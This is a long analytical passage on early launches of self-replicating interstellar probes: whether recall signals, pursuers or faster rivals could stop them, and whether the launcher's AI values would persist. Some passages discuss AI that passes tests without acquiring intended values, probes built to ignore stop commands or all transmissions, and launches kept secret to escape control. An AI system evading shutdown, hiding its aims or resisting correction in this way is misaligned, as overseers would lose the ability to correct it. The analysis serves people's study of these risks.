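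Satellites in low orbit are easy to find because they keep coming back, whereas a departing probe passes only once. The news about Swarm broke eight weeks after the launch. In that time, a probe at 0.1c would travel more than 30 times the distance from the sun to Neptune. Radar would be little help that far out, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. An object that gives a clear echo at 1,000 km gives one 22 billion times weaker at the distance of the Moon, which a probe at 0.1c would reach in 13 seconds. Success in tracking objects around Earth is therefore little evidence that anyone could follow a small, fast object through the outer solar system.

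The second case involved living things aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed on the Moon in April 2019. It carried a "Lunar Library", a small archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation. The mission's officials had approved the library, but not the human DNA and tardigrades (microscopic animals that can survive for years in a dried-out state) that the foundation's co-founder Nova Spivack and an engineer added a few weeks before handing it over. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* quotes Spivack from an interview: "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing."

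US regulators had asked about the cargo. Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here* lists questions about its size and weight, its owner, any hazardous materials and what it would do in space. But The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* points out that the process relies on applicants to answer honestly. When the story came out, an interviewer on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) asked what would stop another billionaire from landing something that could do real damage. The guest, a journalist, agreed that this worried many people.

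The tardigrades were harmless. Physics World notes that they cannot revive without water, and they lay inside layers of metal and resin. They also only had to travel as passengers, whereas a probe bound for another star needs a launcher that no ordinary rocket can replace. A closer parallel is a 30-gram replicator, if anyone can make one, hidden in cargo bound for an asteroid, where it could build the collectors and the launcher. A 500-tonne replicator would be too large to hide this way.

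The public knows about both payloads because a regulator found out or the person responsible told journalists. Nobody knows how many others there have been, if any.

### Catching up with a message

Suppose that humanity discovers a launch some time later and wants to stop the probe. A radio or laser signal travels faster than any probe, so it will always catch up if the probe keeps going and space is not expanding appreciably. Let v be the probe's speed as a fraction of c, d the delay before the signal leaves, and t the time since the launch. The probe has then covered a distance vt and the signal has covered t − d. They meet when the two are equal:

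$$vt = t - d \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{d}{1-v}$$

If people send a recall signal a time d after launch, it reaches the probe 2d after launch at a probe speed of 0.5c, 5d at 0.8c, and 100d at 0.99c. If they took a year to respond to a launch at 0.99c, the signal would arrive a century after the launch, when the probe was 99 light-years away. Only about 14 years would have passed on the probe's clock.

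The more useful question is whether the message arrives before the probe has landed. At a destination L light-years away, it does if

$$d < L\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right)$$

If a probe is going to Alpha Centauri at 0.1c, humanity has 39 years after launch to send a recall order that will reach it before it arrives. If it is going to the Andromeda galaxy at 0.99c, humanity has about 25,000 years. At a given speed, a longer journey leaves more time to send the order. This is encouraging, because the launches that are hardest to chase leave the most time for a message.

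The probe must also be able to detect the recall signal. A one-gigawatt laser with a mirror a kilometre wide would light up a spot about two million kilometres across at 99 light-years. A detector of one square centimetre on a probe receding at 0.99c would receive nearly 9,000 photons a second from it, plenty for a short coded message. But the sender must know the probe's course well enough to aim the beam at it, or else use a wider and weaker beam. Across millions of light-years the signal would be far too weak for so small a detector. It would make more sense to signal the replicator after it lands, when it could build a larger receiver, although it would already have started work by then.

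### Whether the probe would obey

A probe can be called back only if it has a receiver and is programmed to obey a stop command, both of which a cooperative launcher could build in. The command needs authentication, since otherwise any rival with a transmitter could disable the probe.

A simple method uses a secret number and a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Before the launch, the builders choose a long random number, apply the function to it and store only the result on the probe, which passes it on to every copy. When a message arrives, a probe applies the function to the number in the message and shuts down if the result matches the stored one. Anyone who captured a probe and took it apart would find nothing that helped them send the command. Digital signatures extend this idea by letting the holder of one secret key authenticate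 many different orders.

The weak point is the secret kept at home, because whoever steals it can stop every probe and all its descendants, or threaten to. The owners could split the secret among seven institutions so that any five could reconstruct it. This would make theft harder, but any three institutions could then block a justified order by refusing to take part or by ceasing to exist. Over a journey of a million years, nobody can promise that the scheme will outlast its institutions or that mathematicians will not find a way to reverse the one-way function.

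How much a thief gains by stealing the key depends on what the command can do. If it only stops the probes, their owner can send more. If it can also change their instructions, the thief acquires an industry in another star system without launching anything. The broadcast updates that Ellery expects carry this risk, because a probe that accepts new designs from its makers will accept them from anyone who has the makers' key. Allowing only a stop order would limit the damage from theft, but a designer who worried more about having chosen the wrong values would accept the greater risk so that the probes could be revised.

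A determined launcher would leave out the stop command. If the small, dogmatic group that Olson describes included one, opponents could halt the probes after launch by stealing the key or threatening its holder, and members who lost their faith might use it too. *Eternity in six hours* notes that a single decision-maker could set the programming of a fleet of probes and make it unchangeable. A launcher could even falsely claim to have included a stop command, and nobody could inspect the probe after launch to check.

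Stop commands are therefore a remedy for mistakes. Thomas Austin, for example, might well have welcomed a way to call back his rabbits. But stop commands offer no protection against someone who has considered everyone else's objections and launched anyway.

### The chase

If the probe will not listen, the remaining option is to go after it. A pursuer that leaves after a delay d at speed u covers u(t − d) by time t, so it draws level when

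$$u(t-d) = vt \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{ud}{u-v}$$

When u is close to 1, this is nearly the same as the result for a signal. A pursuer at 0.99c catches a probe at 0.5c after 2.02d, and one at 0.8c after 5.2d. It cannot catch a probe that is also moving at 0.99c. A pursuer at 0.999c would catch that probe after 111d, but would need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as the 0.99c pursuer.

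A pursuer that draws level with the probe must still stop it. If the faster pursuer leaves one year after the probe, it catches up 110 light-years from home. Relative to the probe, it approaches at 0.82c, so a grain of about a hundred-millionth of a gram would hit with the energy of the grenade blast that the probe can just survive. If the pursuers knew the probe's course to within a millionth of a radian, or a fifth of an arcsecond, a cloud of such grains would have to be some two trillion metres wide by the time it reached the probe. Putting one grain on every square centimetre would take as much material as an asteroid nearly 70 km across, and accelerating that to 0.999c would take more than 60 years of the sun's entire output. A craft that could steer would need far less material and energy, but it would have to find a cold object the width of a fingernail in the dark.

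Pursuers would do better to head for the destination, where the probe has to stop. They might even arrive first. But they would need to know where it is going, and the launch direction gives only a rough idea. If they knew the launch direction to within one degree, about 310,000 of the 4.13 billion galaxies in range of a 0.99c probe would still be candidates. The launcher could also hide the destination by first sending the probe to a staging point outside the Galaxy, so that its direction on leaving the sun revealed nothing about where it went next.

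In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) treat this as a problem of policing, asking what happens when law enforcement pursues criminals through space or when powerful groups try to constrain weaker ones. They assume, as *Eternity in six hours* does, that people can copy natural processes, and also that people can use each new supply of resources to expand their manufacturing. They conclude that competing groups would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand on a huge scale and claim as many resources as possible. Both would be relatively easy for any reasonably large spacefaring group, and the powerful could expand in this way to prevent others from fleeing.

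The formulas support the claim that fugitives who travel as fast as physics and engineering allow cannot be overtaken in flight. But police who leave later at the same speed can still reach most destinations, arriving later by roughly the length of their delay. Whether they can then enforce anything depends on what the fugitives have built in the meantime. The fugitives escape permanently only if they reach a galaxy so distant that the expansion of the universe carries it out of range before the police can get there. If the police left a thousand years late at 0.99c, fewer than a thousand of the 4.13 billion reachable galaxies would be safe from them, and those take the longest to reach.

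But a fugitive needs only one of them. Sandberg adds that a slower group can also settle permanently out of reach if its head start is large enough. This gives the advantage to those who want to get away, at least if they care more about being left alone than about how much of the universe they get. A launcher who wants to fill many galaxies has to leave most of its probes where others can follow.

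### Where communication ends

The expansion of the universe also cuts off messages, but not equally in both directions. Olson points out that if the probes are fast, seven out of eight of the galaxies they eventually reach can never send a message back to the Milky Way.

The reason is quite simple. Let χ<sub>h</sub> be the distance to the cosmic event horizon, the limit for light that leaves today. It is about 16 billion light-years after dividing out the expansion of space. A probe moving at almost the speed of light uses up χ of it on the way to a galaxy at distance χ. A message that leaves when the probe arrives can cover only what remains, so it gets home if

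$$\chi \le \chi_h - \chi, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \chi \le \frac{\chi_h}{2}$$

A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so it contains about an eighth of the galaxies. By the same reasoning, a probe that kept up a constant 0.5c would have a smaller total range, and about 70 per cent of the galaxies within that range could not reply.

Even fewer galaxies allow two-way communication. A cautious launcher could have its probes request permission from home on arrival and wait for the answer before they start building. The probe, the request and the reply would each have to cross the full distance at or near the speed of light. This works only out to a third of χ<sub>h</sub>, which includes one in 27 of the galaxies within χ<sub>h</sub>. Probes sent to the rest would never receive a reply.

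Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so any ground rules have to be in place before the parties lose contact. But an order sent from home within about the next two billion years could still reach any galaxy that a probe launched now at 0.99c could reach. Light leaving now can eventually reach galaxies 4.71 billion parsecs away, while the probe can get no farther than 4.09 billion. The cautious launcher could make its probes wait for permission that people at home would send without being asked, which would give humanity much longer to deliberate. However, people at home would never find out whether the probes in most of those galaxies had waited.

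## Whether later, faster probes could overtake the first

Premise 4 is that nobody can overtake the first probes with probes launched later. A later launcher only has to get a probe to the same destination first and take possession, without having to find the earlier probe or stop it in flight. Whether the later probe arrives first depends on the distance, the two speeds and the length of the head start.

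### How long a faster rival can wait

Suppose that the first probe travels at speed v<sub>1</sub> towards a destination L light-years away. A rival leaves d years later at a higher speed v<sub>2</sub>, with both speeds given as fractions of c. The first probe arrives after L/v<sub>1</sub> years and the rival after d + L/v<sub>2</sub> years. Sandberg compares the two and finds that the rival wins if

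$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

Because L multiplies the left-hand side, even a tiny difference in speed matters over a long enough distance. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by one part in a billion, or about 30 centimetres per second.

Olson considers probes that travel at 0.50c and a competitor's that travel at 0.51c. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the faster probes save

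$$2{,}500{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.50}-\frac{1}{0.51}\right) \approx 98{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Olson rounds this to 100,000 years and thinks it could be enough time to capture the whole galaxy. A head start of a decade, or even a millennium, would not keep the slower probes ahead.

The table gives the longest delay that a faster rival can afford.

| Destination | Distance in light-years | 0.51c against 0.50c | 0.999c against 0.99c |
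|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Across a galaxy like the Milky Way | 100,000 | 3,900 years | 900 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 98,000 years | 23,000 years |
| A distant galaxy | 1 billion | 39 million years | 9 million years |

The formula leaves out the expansion of the universe, which would lengthen the delays in the bottom row to about 53 million and 10.5 million years for coasting probes. It also leaves out dust in the Milky Way's disc, which would stop most probes at these speeds long before they had crossed the galaxy.

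Probes launched first at speed v<sub>1</sub> stay ahead of later probes travelling at v<sub>2</sub> out to a distance equal to the delay divided by the difference between 1/v<sub>1</sub> and 1/v<sub>2</sub>. If the first probes travel at 0.99c and the later ones at 0.999c, each year of head start adds 110 light-years to that distance. With a century's lead, the first probes would reach every star within 11,000 light-years before their rivals, but the rivals would reach every other galaxy first.

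If the first probes are slow, faster ones may overtake them before they reach even the nearest stars. A probe travelling at 0.1c will beat a later rival at 0.2c only to stars within a fifth of a light-year for each year of head start. A 20-year head start extends that range to 4 light-years, just short of Alpha Centauri. A group with a heavy replicator and little energy could face this problem, because it would probably have to launch slowly.

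### When waiting stops paying

A launcher who expects better engines has a reason to wait, and may have the same reason next year. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes the incessant obsolescence postulate, which holds that whenever someone launches an interstellar probe, a later one will arrive sooner with more modern equipment. The paper adds that the postulate must eventually stop holding. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) calls the problem the incentive trap and credits Andrew Kennedy with showing in 2006 that the total time spent waiting and traveling has a minimum if speeds grow exponentially.

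The minimum is easy to find. If speed grows at a rate g per year from v<sub>0</sub>, the time from now until arrival for someone who waits t years is

$$T(t) = t + \frac{L}{v_0 e^{gt}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives L/v = 1/g, so the best time to leave is when the journey would take 1/g years. If speeds grow by 2 per cent a year, that is when the trip would take 50 years. For Alpha Centauri, that means leaving when probes can travel at about 0.09c.

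For destinations more than 50 light-years away, the same rule gives a speed faster than light, so the assumption of steady growth must fail before that speed is reached. As *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap* points out, the growth laws break down as v approaches c. But a probe's momentum per kilogram can keep growing. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, the best time to leave for Andromeda would be when probes could reach about 0.99999c, some 170 years after they could first reach 0.99c.

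With the antimatter rocket described earlier, launching a probe at 0.999c takes about 27 times as much energy as launching one at 0.99c. The faster probe must weigh nearly eight times as much at launch because it needs more fuel to stop, and each kilogram takes three and a half times as much energy to launch. But if a civilisation's energy supply doubled every year, it would grow 27-fold in less than five years. A launcher that waited that long to send the faster probe would lose only the stars within about 520 light-years to a rival that left immediately at 0.99c, and would reach all the more distant ones first.

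Heat from collisions with interstellar gas would eventually limit a probe's speed. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre on a side would reach the melting point of iron at 0.997c, and a metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre at 0.99995c. If a probe launched at the rod's top speed, even a rival travelling at the speed of light would have to leave within two hours to reach Alpha Centauri first, or within about 140 years to reach Andromeda first. Premise 4 is therefore close to true for launches at technological maturity and quite often false for earlier ones.

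### A race between unequal groups

Sandberg's model of a race starts with two groups in the same place, both able to turn matter completely into energy. A group with resources of mass R makes a share f of them into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. The energy that the probes need must equal the energy available:

$$(\gamma-1)\,fRc^2 = (1-f)\,Rc^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma=\frac{1}{f}, \qquad \frac{v}{c}=\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

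A group that makes half its resources into probes and converts the rest into launch energy can send them at 0.87c. A rival with twice the resources can make the same mass of probes from a quarter of its resources and send them at 0.97c. Over 100,000 light-years, the rival's probes could leave 12,000 years later and still arrive first.

The poorer group can respond by concentrating on a few valuable targets and sending fewer, faster probes to them. If the richer group learns of the plan, it can do the same and win again, but it must leave some other targets for later. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and unpredictable targeting to matter a great deal.

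Near the speed limit, the richer group can no longer use its extra energy to go faster. The outcome then depends on whose probes happen to survive, and each side may launch unreliable probes rather than let the other go unopposed. The richer group still has an advantage, because it can send more probes and take the safe targets while the poorer group gambles on the risky ones.

Sandberg thinks that rational groups might all wait for technological maturity. But a poorer group that waits can expect to lose, so it has a reason to launch early and secretly. If it launched at 0.99c and kept the secret for ten years, a rival that then launched at 0.999c could not beat it to any star within 1,100 light-years. At Sandberg's average star density, that region contains more than ten million star systems. Secrecy would not help the group reach distant galaxies first, because that would take a head start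 of thousands of years, and no secret would plausibly last that long.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* considers a similar contest between humans and an AI that does not share their goals. If the AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, the humans could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and copying whatever it does, and hope to get 99 per cent of the universe. By the same reasoning, a majority with 99 times the resources of one group could answer that group's launch with 99 launches of its own.

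Overtaking the first probes with faster ones works best for distant galaxies, where a late start matters little. It works badly for nearby stars, and it requires the majority to give up something the minority may not care about, such as time to deliberate. If the minority threatens to destroy the stars, a majority that values them cannot credibly make the same threat.

### Gathering fuel first

A poorer group may also be able to arrive first by gathering resources from nearby stars before heading for its target. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends its probes directly to a destination 200 light-years away. They travel at 0.83c and arrive after 240 years. The other group's probes can reach only 0.55c, so a direct trip would take 361 years. If that group first spreads to nearby stars and then uses everything it has gathered for a single dash,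 it arrives after 214 years.

The plan works because the group spreads in all directions, so its resources grow with the cube of the time t that it spends gathering. The energy factor for the dash is

$$\gamma(t) = 1 + kt^3$$

where k depends on the density of resources, the speed of the local expansion and the total mass of the probes. The group needs at least seven years to gather enough energy to win. After 40 years its rival's lead is too great, because even light would need another 200 years to reach the destination. By the same formula, the best time to start the dash is after about 12 years.

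The example works only if the group can use new resources almost immediately. At 0.55c, the group would take eight years to reach the nearest star, leaving about four years to build an industry there and launch from it. Sandberg acknowledges that slow construction could defeat the plan and cites an earlier estimate of 40 years for putting a system's resources to use. Adding 40 years to the example would make the group lose by 14 years instead of winning by 26. Over 2,000 light-years, however, the group would still win by more than 300 years even with the added 40.

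Sandberg calls the direct launch "a major strategic mistake", since the richer group could have claimed the nearby stars itself. An early launcher is likewise most likely to win the nearby systems. It could use them to power faster probes to distant galaxies, so it would not necessarily lose those galaxies. But once both sides can reach the speed limit, extra star systems would no longer make the early launcher's probes faster.

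### Probes that improve on the way

The overtaking formula assumes that a probe never gets faster after launch. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post responding to *Eternity in six hours*, proposes probes that speed up on the way. According to the post, lying inert for millions of years wastes the journey, and a probe could instead gather matter, copy itself and carry AIs or simulated people who continue to do research. If they raised its speed from 0.99c to 0.999c, it would beat inert probes launched earlier. It would also stay ahead of probes launched later at 0.999c because of its head start.

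Copying during the journey could also help at the destination. In the post's example, an inert probe leaves for a distant galaxy and a self-copying one follows 10,000 years later at the same speed. The inert probe arrives 10,000 years earlier (the post gives 20,000 by mistake), so the probes it sends out can spread at most 10,000 light-years before the self-copying one arrives. In a disc 100,000 light-years across, that is at most 4 per cent of the area if the inert probe landed at the centre. The self-copying probe, by then a fleet, takes the rest at once. But the first launcher could avoid this by sending separate probes to many parts of the galaxy, which requires more energy but no factory in flight.

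Readers of the post objected that collecting matter slows a probe down, because the probe has to accelerate that matter to its own speed. There is also very little to collect. At the average density of ordinary matter in the universe, a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre would sweep up about a microgram on its way to Andromeda. To gather a tonne, it would need a scoop about 11 km wide.

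Stopping at stars or galaxies along the route looks more practical. One reader argued that the detours would take more time than the extra speed would save. For a speed increase from 0.99c to 0.999c, this is true if the route averages more than about eight degrees off the straight line, and the limit is lower once time spent stopped is included. A single 40-year stop would make up for the lost time if the probe still had at least 4,400 light-years to go.

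Stopping to accelerate again would help slower probes more than faster ones, because slower probes gradually lose speed as the universe expands. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong in which a probe launched at 0.5c reaches 1.24 billion parsecs if it only coasts, and 2.31 billion parsecs if it stops every billion years and accelerates again. This is 86 per cent farther and brings more than six times as many galaxies within range.

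An early launcher would not need researchers on board, because its supporters at home could transmit better engine designs to the probe in flight or at its next stop. The probe would need material, energy and a working factory to use them. The launcher would also have to let it accept instructions from home, which would create risks of theft and interference.

### Whether a race would burn the prize

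If speed decides who owns a star system, competitors may put everything they have into speed. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses economic theory to predict the outcome of such a race. In its model, colonists launch "seeds" from one star system to the next, nobody can enforce property rights in an empty system, and the first to land keeps it. Colonists differ in what they want, but after many generations only those who put speed first remain at the leading edge, because everyone else has fallen behind.

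Colonists at the edge choose how far each seed flies, x, and the time between generations, T. They try to make x/T as large as possible while leaving at least one successful descendant on average. Hanson shows that at a stable edge, exactly one seed from each system succeeds. If two did, the colonists could have advanced faster by leaving earlier with fewer seeds or by aiming farther. They therefore use whatever they can gather quickly to launch more seeds, nearly all of which die.

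Hanson compares a race among colonists to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". The trunks may contain most of the wood. Colonists who took all of a sunlike star's light for a century and then moved on would use about a hundred-millionth of the light it emits over its lifetime. Hanson does not estimate the share of resources that a race would destroy. He allows that slower colonists could follow and use what is left, and says that leaving them out may be the most serious omission in his analysis.

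Sandberg doubts that a race would waste much. In Hanson's model, selection works through many short jumps, whereas launches aimed directly at distant galaxies need only a few generations. Even great speed costs little compared with the prize. Suppose that someone could turn a mass equal to the sun's into probes and launch energy with perfect efficiency. By Sandberg's method, this would be enough to send 54,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96c to each of 10<sup>22</sup> stars, his estimate for the reachable universe. (His report gives a tenth of that amount, apparently because of an arithmetical slip.)

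He thinks uncontrolled settlement could still do harm. Competitors at the speed limit might keep adding probes for more chances to win, and early conflicts could waste resources that would be far more useful later. He cites an argument that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>, so how quickly settlers use resources after arrival may matter more than how much they use to get there.

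An online exchange in 2026 showed that the question remains open. One participant thought that a tiny share of resources would buy an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so spending more would bring no further advantage. Another replied that competitors could still spend more on extra colony ships and warships, and offered a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A and B spend c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> on the contest, A ends up with

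$$U_A = 0.5 - c_A + \frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}$$

Each player does best to keep burning resources until an extra unit wins only one unit in return. With two equal players this happens at c = 0.25, so each burns half of what it owns. They then divide the second galaxy equally, as they would have if both had burned the same trivial amount. The loss grows with the number of players, and ten equal players would burn 90 per cent of the first galaxy.

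The result depends on the assumption that extra spending always wins extra territory. That is doubtful for spending on speed, because no probe can exceed the speed of light, but more plausible for spending on warships and spare probes. A third participant had once thought Hanson was probably right, but after studying the question saw no strong argument either way and put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources at about 30 per cent.

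Both players gain if both spend less, so an agreement could make the contest unnecessary. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". His 1998 model gives some reason to expect that they will have time to coordinate. Under fairly broad assumptions, colonists who want to stay at the leading edge do not leave until growth at home begins to slow, because a growing economy can soon launch more and better seeds.

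### Holding a star system

Arriving first helps only if the first probes can hold the territory they reach. If defence is easier than attack, a small lead becomes permanent ownership. If attack is easier, a later launcher with more resources could take what an earlier one had seized, even near home.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of war between two mature civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda. Lasers would give no warning, since nothing travels faster than light. Wiblin's figures imply that a laser powered by all the stars in a galaxy could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat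 that had changed course.

Attackers could also use projectiles that steer themselves as they approach. These travel more slowly than light, so a defender who saw them leave Andromeda at 0.9c would have about 280,000 years to prepare. Pushing a projectile slightly off course takes much less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would have to brake, and defenders would see their exhaust long before they arrived. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that settlers will divide up the universe's resources during a fairly short settlement phase.

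The defender's advantages shrink as the attacker's base gets closer. If a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, an attacker in Andromeda aiming by light that left before the change could miss it by 35 times the distance from the sun to Neptune. An attacker at Alpha Centauri would miss by less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and a slightly wider beam might compensate. At 0.99c, a projectile fired from Alpha Centauri would arrive only 16 days after the light from its launch. Defence dominance between galaxies is therefore not good evidence of defence dominance between neighbouring stars, where the first human launches would probably go.

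Wiblin's defender is also a prepared civilisation that has spread through a galaxy, whereas an early launcher's replicator may have only just landed. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone expects fights soon after landing to favour the attacker, because the first arrival will have had no time to prepare. He suggests that building a small Dyson swarm might take about 20 years, after which he thinks an attacker would need about five times the defender's resources, and possibly 20 times. The defender could repair damage on the spot and react immediately, while a distant attacker would have to fire without knowing what defences it would meet and then occupy the system.

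These ratios are Stone's own opinion, but applying the overtaking formula to his 20 years shows how much they matter. Suppose the early launcher has a century's lead at 0.99c over a rival at 0.999c. It arrives at least 20 years ahead only at stars within about 8,800 light-years, and the rival arrives at least 20 years ahead beyond about 13,200 light-years. Between those distances, neither has time to prepare, so arriving first may not be decisive. With a head start of less than 20 years, the early launcher would have no secure system anywhere. If the replicator needed 500 years to build its factory, as Freitas's design does, even a century's lead would not secure any system.

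Sandberg's race model leaves out war by assuming that nobody can take a system from its owner. His reason is that a defender able to turn matter into energy could threaten scorched earth, wasting the system's resources so that the invader gained less than it had used in the attack. He acknowledges that this threat would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources. For example, someone might send police probes to stop what the owner was doing, and might accept an empty system as a success.

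The threat to destroy a star's resources is also weak at first, because a newly landed replicator has no means of carrying it out. Later the threat could work very well, particularly if the launcher had built machines that were certain to act on it. People who regretted an early launch would then have to choose between leaving the star system to its owner and having its resources destroyed.

Nobody has fought a war between stars, and the balance between attack and defence depends on equipment that does not exist. The most efficient structures, such as Dyson swarms, may be the easiest to hit, so safety could require scattering industry at great expense. Nobody knows how well a small settlement could detect cold projectiles, or whether a weapon could start a destructive chain reaction. In a Nautilus article, Torres argues that settling space could make human annihilation more likely, drawing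 partly on theories of conflict between states. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of general conflict is "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

A star system that no fleet could conquer might still be vulnerable to messages. *Space settlement and the time of perils* warns that a hostile AI or a harmful ideology could spread between settlements at the speed of light. An early launcher could protect its replicators by making them ignore every transmission, but then no later message could make them share a system or give it up.

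## How faithfully the launcher's values would persist

A replicator that ignores every transmission has only the values it carried from home. Premise 5 is that those values persist at the destinations, and it can fail in three ways. The launcher may fail to install the values it intended. The probe or its copies may lose or corrupt the data that encode those values. Or the data may survive intact, but the machines may meet circumstances nobody foresaw and stop behaving as the launcher intended. The early debate about mutation was mostly about corrupted data, which now looks like the easiest of these failures to prevent.

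### Installing the values

A launcher that trains its AI cannot simply look up what goals the AI has learned. The agent in Thorstad's example, which came to value keys instead of the chests they opened, might have seemed well trained as long as keys were scarce. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik suggests that erratic behaviour may become more common as software learns more of its goals instead of having them programmed in.

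An AI can pass every test its trainers thought of without acquiring the value they intended. A launcher could test a probe's AI for decades and still not know how it would behave alone in a galaxy with an industry under its control. Unlike a company whose model misbehaves, the launcher couldn't retrain the AI if the probe ignored its transmissions.

If the probes were launched with the wrong values, better copying would make the error worse, because every descendant would inherit them. The safeguards described below would protect those values as effectively as the right ones.

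If computers can one day run copies of human minds, a launcher could send copies of a person instead of training an AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who knew the person copied would have a fair idea of what the copies on a probe wanted. But people change their minds, so solving the installation problem this way would make the third kind of failure more likely.

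### Preserving the data

The simplest way to protect data is to keep several copies and let them vote. Suppose that each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With five copies, the majority gives the wrong answer only if at least three of them are wrong:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k} \approx 10p^3 = 10 \times (0.001)^3 = 10^{-8}$$

Keeping five copies of the data and taking the majority value for each bit reduces the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100 million. That would still leave some 80 million wrong bits in a petabyte (8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits). A machine therefore has to compare the copies often, before many errors build up, and reset every copy to the majority value.

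*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the best-known case that machine goals could last a very long time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. When a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte intact for a billion years, a co-author calculated the answer from the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10<sup>-11</sup> per bit per day. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting that long without an error. With three copies, compared every day and corrected by majority, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of having none.

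Voting does not help if an accident destroys the whole device. The same author assumed that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster on any day and that somebody replaces a lost copy within a day. Five sites would then have a 99.96 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without all failing at once. Together, the two precautions take 25 times the original storage. Both calculations treat failures as independent, so neither would hold if a design flaw struck every site on the same day.

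They also assume that somebody keeps the power on and replaces worn-out hardware, which nobody could do for a dormant probe. At the same error rate, about one bit in 180 in each copy would be wrong after a million years without a vote, and a vote among five copies would then leave roughly 13 billion errors in the petabyte. With 21 copies, the expected number of errors would be well below one. At the storage density of DNA, all 21 would weigh about a fifth of a milligram, which is little even for a 30-gram replicator. Over a billion years of the probe's own time, each bit would flip five times on average and the copies would be useless, so a probe on such a journey would have to power up periodically and compare them.

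### One mutant or a whole fleet

Errors in copying from one probe to the next are a further risk. Wiley estimates that exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. He thinks engineered copying can manage this, because the world's computers copy data far more times than that every second and hardly ever make an undetected error.

Copying would have to be much more reliable to ensure that no probe ever mutated than to keep the launcher's values almost everywhere. If each replication had a one-in-a-trillion chance of an undetected change, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mutant somewhere in the Galaxy, and Sagan and Newman feared that one would be enough. But if every probe had two offspring, a line of descent would be only about 37 generations long, so the chance that any particular star had received altered instructions would be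 less than 1 in 25 billion.

Two papers consider whether mutant probes might prey on normal ones. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) considers mutants that give up exploring to hunt normal probes, but notes that they would have trouble catching them because their top speed would be no higher. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes probes that recognise any machine of sufficiently similar design as their own kind. A single mutation might change both that recognition and the search for materials, producing a predator that feeds only on the original type. The paper compares one possible safeguard to the way a cell with irreparable DNA may destroy itself, a process that sometimes fails in living bodies and can result in cancer.

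Accepting copies that are "similar enough" also means that, if each generation checks its offspring only against itself, small changes can add up to a large one over many generations. Digital data allow a stricter test. Each probe can carry a short fingerprint of the original instructions and start only copies that match it. A copy with even one changed bit would almost certainly fail, and every generation would be held to the same standard.

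### Kowald's failing factories

A self-replicating probe with perfect data could still build faulty copies of itself. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) compares a replicator to a living cell. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins, so inaccurate ribosomes can build even less accurate ones. Biologists who modelled this process in the 1970s found that above a certain accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level. Below it, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, which they called an error catastrophe.

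Kowald thinks probes would face the same danger, because worn or inexact tools make inexact tools. He stresses that this could happen without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. In his model, the quality S of the machinery falls by a constant factor q in each generation n, and the time T needed to build the next probe rises as S approaches a level S<sub>d</sub> at which building stops:

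$$S(n) = q^n, \qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n)-S_d}$$

He sets q at 0.95 and S<sub>d</sub> at 0.1, and chooses k so that the first copy takes 500 years, as in Freitas's design. The probes travel at 0.01c between stars 5 light-years apart. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and need another 114,000 for the next 100. Expansion stops short of 225 light-years, after about 45 generations. Without the loss of quality, the probes would get that far in 45,000 years.

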